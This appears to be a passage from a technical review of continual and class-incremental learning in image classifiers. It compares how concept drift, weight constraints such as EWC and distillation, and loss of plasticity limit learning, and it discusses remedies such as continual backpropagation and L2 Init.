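Replacing images always brings G closer to G_new, and replacing half of them achieves most of the gain. But the formula shows harm only if the two gradients point in different directions. The proof includes the claim that their similarity falls under significant drift and can become negative, but it doesn't derive this from the change in the images.

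In the last layer, the gradient on class k's weight vector is the feature vector times p_k − 1 if the image belongs to the class, and times p_k if it does not, where p_k is the predicted probability of class k. Two images with the same label therefore have factors of the same sign for every class. The final features of a standard ResNet-18 are never negative, so the inner product of the two gradients cannot be negative either. As long as the labels stay the same, old and new photographs of wolves never produce opposing gradients in the last layer, although they may in earlier layers.

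In a two-class problem, changing an image's label, unlike changing its appearance, reverses the direction of its gradient on the last layer. The argument therefore applies most strongly to Korycki and Krawczyk's changing opinions, where old exemplars were most clearly harmful.

The direction of G also depends on the lengths of the gradients. If the network already fits its stored images well, G_old is close to zero and G points in almost the same direction as G_new. G_old starts to oppose G_new only once learning the new images makes the network misclassify the old ones.

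Even a large angle is not harmful in itself, because replaying unchanged classes also turns the gradient away from the newest data, and this is how replay prevents forgetting. Replaying old wolf photographs is harmful only because the network will never again have to classify wolves that look like that.

Ashrafee and colleagues plotted the features of test images from the first two CIFAR-10 classes after each task, but they did not measure gradients. The classes stayed apart without drift and overlapped when drift occurred at task 3. A network that had never trained on scrambled images would produce the same overlap.

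### Ten years of ordinary photographs

To test a more realistic change than scrambled pixels, Ashrafee and colleagues used CLEAR-10, which contains photographs of ten classes from 2004 to 2014. The networks learned two classes per task from the earliest photographs. At two points, the test images of the returning classes switched to photographs from about 2012 to 2014. The memory held 1,000 images.

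| Final accuracy (%) | No drift | Drift, no adaptation | Drift, refreshed memory | Drift, full relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 45.0 | 44.3 | 51.5 | 47.5 |
| ER-ACE | 50.9 | 49.8 | 53.0 | 59.3 |
| CLS-ER | 47.4 | 46.5 | 55.3 | 55.3 |

Eight to ten years of change in appearance lowered performance by about one point, roughly the variation between runs. The adapted networks gained between 3.2 and 9.5 points, far more than they had lost to that change, so most of the gain probably came from the extra training images of old classes.

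The original detector found the change in only about half the cases. A second detector, which compares features instead of uncertainty, found it nearly every time. The test left out Dark Experience Replay++ and SER because of memory constraints, so it does not show how well distilling old outputs works under natural change.

### New classes with a new look

These drift experiments all use replay to protect old classes, and none applies a parameter penalty, feature distillation or expansion to returning classes that have changed. Ashrafee and colleagues leave out methods that freeze parts of the network and add new ones, arguing that these may have difficulty adapting to drift. Korycki and Krawczyk suspect that other approaches have similar problems with drift, and they leave adaptive regularisation and network structures to future work.

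The method in *Generalized Incremental Learning under Concept Drift across Evolving Data Streams* (Yu, Lu and Zhang, 2026) freezes the feature extractor while it learns new classes from a few labelled images, then adapts the model to an unlabelled stream whose images keep changing. It adapts by making the model's predictions on the stream more confident, and it skips images on which the model is very uncertain. Skipping these images guards against learning from wrong guesses, but it may also exclude the images that have changed most. The design shows that Yu, Lu and Zhang did not expect a frozen extractor to cope with drift alone, but it does not measure how much freezing hinders adaptation.

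The argument against rigid constraints under drift therefore relies on reasoning like the wolf example and on tests where conditions change between tasks but old classes do not return.

Kim and Han ran one such test on ImageNet-1K. The first task had 500 classes with clean images, and each of the five later tasks had its own kind of corruption, such as Gaussian noise or blur. In linear probes like those in their main experiment, AFC's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.1% and DER's from 67.3% to 79.3%.

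The constrained network gained about a ninth as much as the expanding one, even though every task brought new classes and a new kind of image. Only the changes within each method are informative, because the starting accuracies differ from those in the main experiment. The test covers only two methods and does not measure how either would relearn an old class.

Magistri and colleagues tested larger changes in style on DN4IL, which has six tasks of 100 classes. Each task uses a different domain, in the order clipart, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real photographs and sketches. They trained the networks from random weights and stored no images.

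| | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| EWC | 9.8 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 10.5 |
| PASS (feature distillation) | 24.4 |
| FeTrIL (frozen) | 31.0 |
| SSRE (feature distillation) | 32.1 |
| FeCAM (frozen) | 36.4 |
| EFC++ | 39.3 |

EFC++, which constrains only the feature directions that old classes use, finished 2.9 points ahead of the frozen FeCAM. The two frozen methods, FeCAM and FeTrIL, did best on clipart, where they had trained their features. EFC++ did better on the later domains except paintings, where FeCAM was ahead and FeTrIL was about level. Magistri and colleagues suggest that the paintings may be more closely related to the clipart. If so, freezing hurt performance most on the images least like those of the first task, as we would expect if rigidity hinders adaptation.

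The overall gap is smaller than one might expect from the argument. In ten cold-start tasks on ImageNet-1K, where image style stays the same, EFC++ outperformed FeCAM by 8.6 points. Large changes in style may also make old classes harder to protect, which would offset part of a plastic network's gains on new classes.

Learning without Forgetting and EWC, which leave the features freer to change, did far worse than the frozen networks. A model that recognised only the last domain, but did so perfectly, would have scored 16.7%. EWC's settings probably also contributed to its result. Its penalty strength was 5,000, while the best strength in the controlled comparison on CIFAR-100 was 100,000.

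## Would the network stop adapting even without constraints?

A network can lose its ability to learn even without constraints, because long training on changing data leaves its weights in a state from which further training makes little progress. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, and it is an alternative explanation for weak results on late classes. A network that learns its tenth task badly under distillation might have learned it badly without distillation too, in which case loosening the constraint would not help.

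### Two thousand pairs of classes

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, created Continual ImageNet, a long sequence of tasks that each involve telling two ImageNet classes apart, such as cats and houses. The 1,000 classes make about half a million pairs. For each pair, a small convolutional network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images and then labelled 200 test images. It had no distillation loss, no penalty for changing its old weights and no frozen layers. Random pairs are equally difficult on average, so falling accuracy over the sequence means that the network is learning less well.

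In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, the preprint of this study, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. A linear classifier, which has no hidden layers, scores about the same. With small learning rates, accuracy rose over the first tasks before it fell.

### Class-incremental learning with all the old images

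The 2024 study also tested class-incremental learning on CIFAR-100. A ResNet-18 trained on five classes, then on ten, and so on up to 100, with 200 passes through the data at each of the 20 stages. Unlike in the usual protocol, every old image stayed in the training set. Because the network trained on all the available classes together, neither forgetting nor the co-observation effect can explain a poor result.

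To allow for the growing number of classes, Dohare and colleagues compared the network at each stage with one trained from random weights on the same classes. Up to 40 classes, the continually trained network was more accurate, so its earlier training helped. After that it fell behind, and with all 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower.

Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues (2025), in *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks*, repeated the experiment with a vision transformer and found a final gap of almost ten points. Much of it came from layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values and then multiplies them by a learned factor γ. During incremental training γ shrank drastically, which also shrank the gradients that reach earlier layers. Replacing γ with 1 + γ cut the gap to four points.

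### What goes wrong inside the network

Dohare and colleagues looked for changes that accompany the decline, using 800 tasks of handwritten digits with differently shuffled pixels. They found three.

- **Inactive units.** If a ReLU unit outputs zero for every image, its gradient is also zero and its weights stop changing. Up to a quarter of the units died in this way, and about 60% with the popular Adam optimiser.
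- **Large weights.** The average weight kept growing, and large weights often make learning slower. For example, a sideways step of 0.1 turns a weight vector of length 1 by almost 6 degrees, but one of length 10 by only 0.6.
- **Low-rank features.** The units became increasingly redundant. The effective rank measures this by dividing the singular values of the feature matrix by their sum and taking the exponential of their entropy. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2.

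These changes don't fully explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made the loss worse even though all three measures stayed about the same as in ordinary training. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that several independent mechanisms cause the loss, and reports that addressing them together almost eliminates it on synthetic benchmarks.

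A more unified account is based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions. Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* that networks lose curved directions as they train. Prakash, He and colleagues (2025) worked out why this would stop learning in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*.

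They analysed a simplified network whose output is linear in its trainable weights. Its error on a new task splits into independent parts, one for each eigenvalue. After K steps with learning rate η, the part for eigenvalue λ has shrunk to (1 − ηλ)^K of its original size. The table gives this fraction for 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01.

| Eigenvalue | Error that remains |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% |
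| 0.1 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 90% |

A network with many large eigenvalues can correct almost any error in the time available. Prakash and colleagues use the term "spectral collapse" for the case where most eigenvalues are close to zero when a new task begins. A network in this state can correct only the few parts of the error that lie in curved directions.

This account also explains the other symptoms. Changing the incoming weights of a dead unit has no effect on the loss, so those directions are flat. Low-rank features also create flat directions in the next layer, because a weight change that acts only on absent feature directions has no effect on the loss. On Continual ImageNet, networks with a larger number of curved directions at the start of a task reached higher accuracy on it, and that number collapsed before the networks failed to learn. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence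 for causation is empirical, because the proof covers only the simplified network.

### Renewing units or weights

If random initial weights are what makes a network trainable, it may help to keep supplying them. Continual backpropagation, the method of Dohare and colleagues, is ordinary training with one extra step after each update:

1. It scores each unit by the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent updates.
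2. It selects a tiny fraction of the lowest-scoring units, leaving out those it replaced recently.
3. It gives them new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so that the new units do not disturb the network's output at first.

In the class-incremental experiment, this replaced about one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 updates. It removed the gap to the retrained network and ended at 76.1% accuracy. On the 5,000th task of Continual ImageNet, the renewed network reached its best accuracy in about 10 passes, compared with 125 for a network starting from scratch.

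Prakash and colleagues could not reproduce continual backpropagation's success in class-incremental learning. It preserved plasticity on their other benchmarks but not on incremental CIFAR-100, where they too compared each method with a network reset at every stage. Their own method, which penalises large weights and rewards a high effective rank, worked on all four benchmarks.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues re-initialised the individual weights with the smallest product of weight and gradient, instead of whole units. On shuffled digits, both methods worked in a network with 100 units per layer, but re-initialising weights worked better with only ten units per layer or with layer normalisation. In the vision transformer, re-initialising weights only partly closed the gap to a freshly trained network.

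None of these methods protects what the network has learned about old classes. Continual backpropagation scores units only on current data, so without old images it could replace a unit used only to recognize wolves and bicycles.

### Why one penalty helps and another hinders

Penalties on the weights are among the most effective remedies for loss of plasticity, which seems to contradict the evidence that they make networks rigid. The contradiction disappears once we ask where each penalty pulls the weights:

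- L2 regularisation: L_new(θ) + λ Σ θ_i²
- L2 Init: L_new(θ) + λ Σ (θ_i − θ_0,i)²
- EWC: L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

L2 regularisation pulls every weight towards zero. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy, 2023) introduced L2 Init, which pulls each weight towards θ_0,i, its random value before any training. EWC pulls each weight towards θ*_i, its value in the last solution.

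Suppose a weight started at 0.2 and has grown to 6 over many tasks. The table shows where it ends up in two cases. In the first, the new task does not use the weight. In the second, the best value for the new task is −1, and the penalty is as strong as the curvature of the new task's loss.

| The penalty pulls towards | New task does not use the weight | New task wants −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −0.5 |
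| The initial value | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| The last solution | 6 | 2.5 |

Each of these penalties keeps the weight from reaching −1. The first two return an idle weight to a small value from which later tasks can use it, but the third keeps it at 6. The L2 Init penalty also does not tighten as tasks accumulate, because its target never changes, whereas EWC adds importance with every task.

L2 Init also causes forgetting. When old images are missing, it pulls the weights that only old classes need back toward their random starting values, just as it does with unused weights. EWC protects those same weights, so the two penalties work against each other in class-incremental learning without exemplars. Kumar and colleagues did not examine forgetting in their study.

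In a comparison with seven other methods, including ordinary training, L2 Init was among the best three on each of five sequences of image tasks. Plain L2 regularisation worked well on shuffled digits and pairs of ImageNet classes, but lost much of its plasticity on the other three sequences. One likely reason is that pulling all weights towards zero lowers the rank of the features, whereas random initial weights have full rank. Pulling weights towards new random values at every step, instead of towards their original values as L2 Init does, worked much worse.

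Plain L2 regularisation, which pulls weights mildly towards zero, does not always preserve plasticity. It did so over 5,000 tasks of Continual ImageNet for Dohare and colleagues, but failed on the same benchmark for Prakash and colleagues. The ResNet that fell 5% behind on CIFAR-100 was also trained with it.

EWC's penalty adds λF_i to the curvature of the total loss along each weight, so the total loss can have substantial curvature even when the network cannot reach a solution to the new task. Checking whether the network is still trainable therefore requires the Hessian of the new task's loss alone.

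### How to tell the causes apart

Low accuracy on new classes can result from a constraint that holds the weights in place or from long training that has left the network less able to learn. To tell these causes apart, an experimenter can copy the network just before a new task and train each copy differently. The numbers in this table are invented. Each is the accuracy on the new classes when the network chooses only among those classes, so a bias towards recent classes cannot inflate it.

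| Training on the new task | Task 3 | Task 300 |
|---|---|---|
| With the constraint | 50 | 50 |
| Without the constraint, from the same weights | 78 | 58 |
| Without the constraint, from fresh random weights | 75 | 75 |

In task 3, removing the constraint restores 28 points and the network does slightly better than a fresh one, so the constraint caused the whole shortfall. In task 300, removing it restores only 8 points, and the network still trails the fresh one by 17. Most of that shortfall comes from the state of the weights, so weakening the constraint would be the wrong remedy.

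Joint training's lead over incremental training combines the effects of rigidity, loss of plasticity, forgetting and co-observation, so it does not by itself show whether the network would stop adapting without constraints. The comparison separates these causes only in a design like that of Dohare and colleagues, where old images stay available and no constraint is present.

Existing class-incremental studies cover parts of this test. Dohare and colleagues, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, and Prakash and colleagues compared continued training with training from fresh weights, but did not test distillation, EWC or freezing. Kim and Han compared constrained methods with fine-tuning, as did Hess and colleagues. The intransigence measure of Chaudhry and colleagues also targets the inability to learn, but Dohare and colleagues object that most of the measured effect vanished without the old classes'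 outputs and that ten tasks are too few.

Still, some of the earlier results can rule out long training as the cause. Long training cannot have reduced a frozen extractor's ability to learn, so whatever it fails to learn is due to freezing. DER provides evidence about the networks whose probe accuracy did not change in Kim and Han's tests. Its new extractors start from weights already trained on the earlier tasks, yet its probe accuracy rose, so those weights could evidently still learn.

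### Why short sequences may hide the effect

The ResNet on CIFAR-100 outperformed the retrained network for the first eight stages. If the experiment had stopped there, it would have shown that earlier training helped and that no plasticity was lost. Dohare and colleagues write that the loss may not occur at all when there are few tasks.

The amount of training matters as well as the number of tasks. Based on the batch size and the number of images, their network had made about 180,000 weight updates by the end of the eighth stage and about a million by the end of the twentieth. An ordinary run of ten CIFAR-100 tasks, with 2,000 exemplars, 170 passes per task and batches of 128 images, makes about 90,000 updates. It ends well before the point at which their network fell behind, so loss of plasticity probably doesn't explain the large deficits on new classes seen with feature distillation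 after ten tasks.

However, how soon a network loses plasticity depends on the setting. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) trained a small network to memorise random labels for handwritten digits, with new labels in each task. Its training accuracy fell from 100% to chance level within 50 tasks. When they blended each set of labels into the next in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. They conclude that benchmarks with sudden changes may overstate the problem. This offers little reassurance for class-incremental learning, where new classes usually arrive all at once.

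In longer class-incremental sequences, constraints and loss of plasticity could both limit adaptation. When Jučas and Pan gave EFC++ one class at a time, its extractor trained on a hundred tasks under a constraint. Feature drift probably accounts for much of its low final accuracy, but without a copy restarted from fresh weights for comparison, it is unclear how much of the shortfall came from loss of plasticity.
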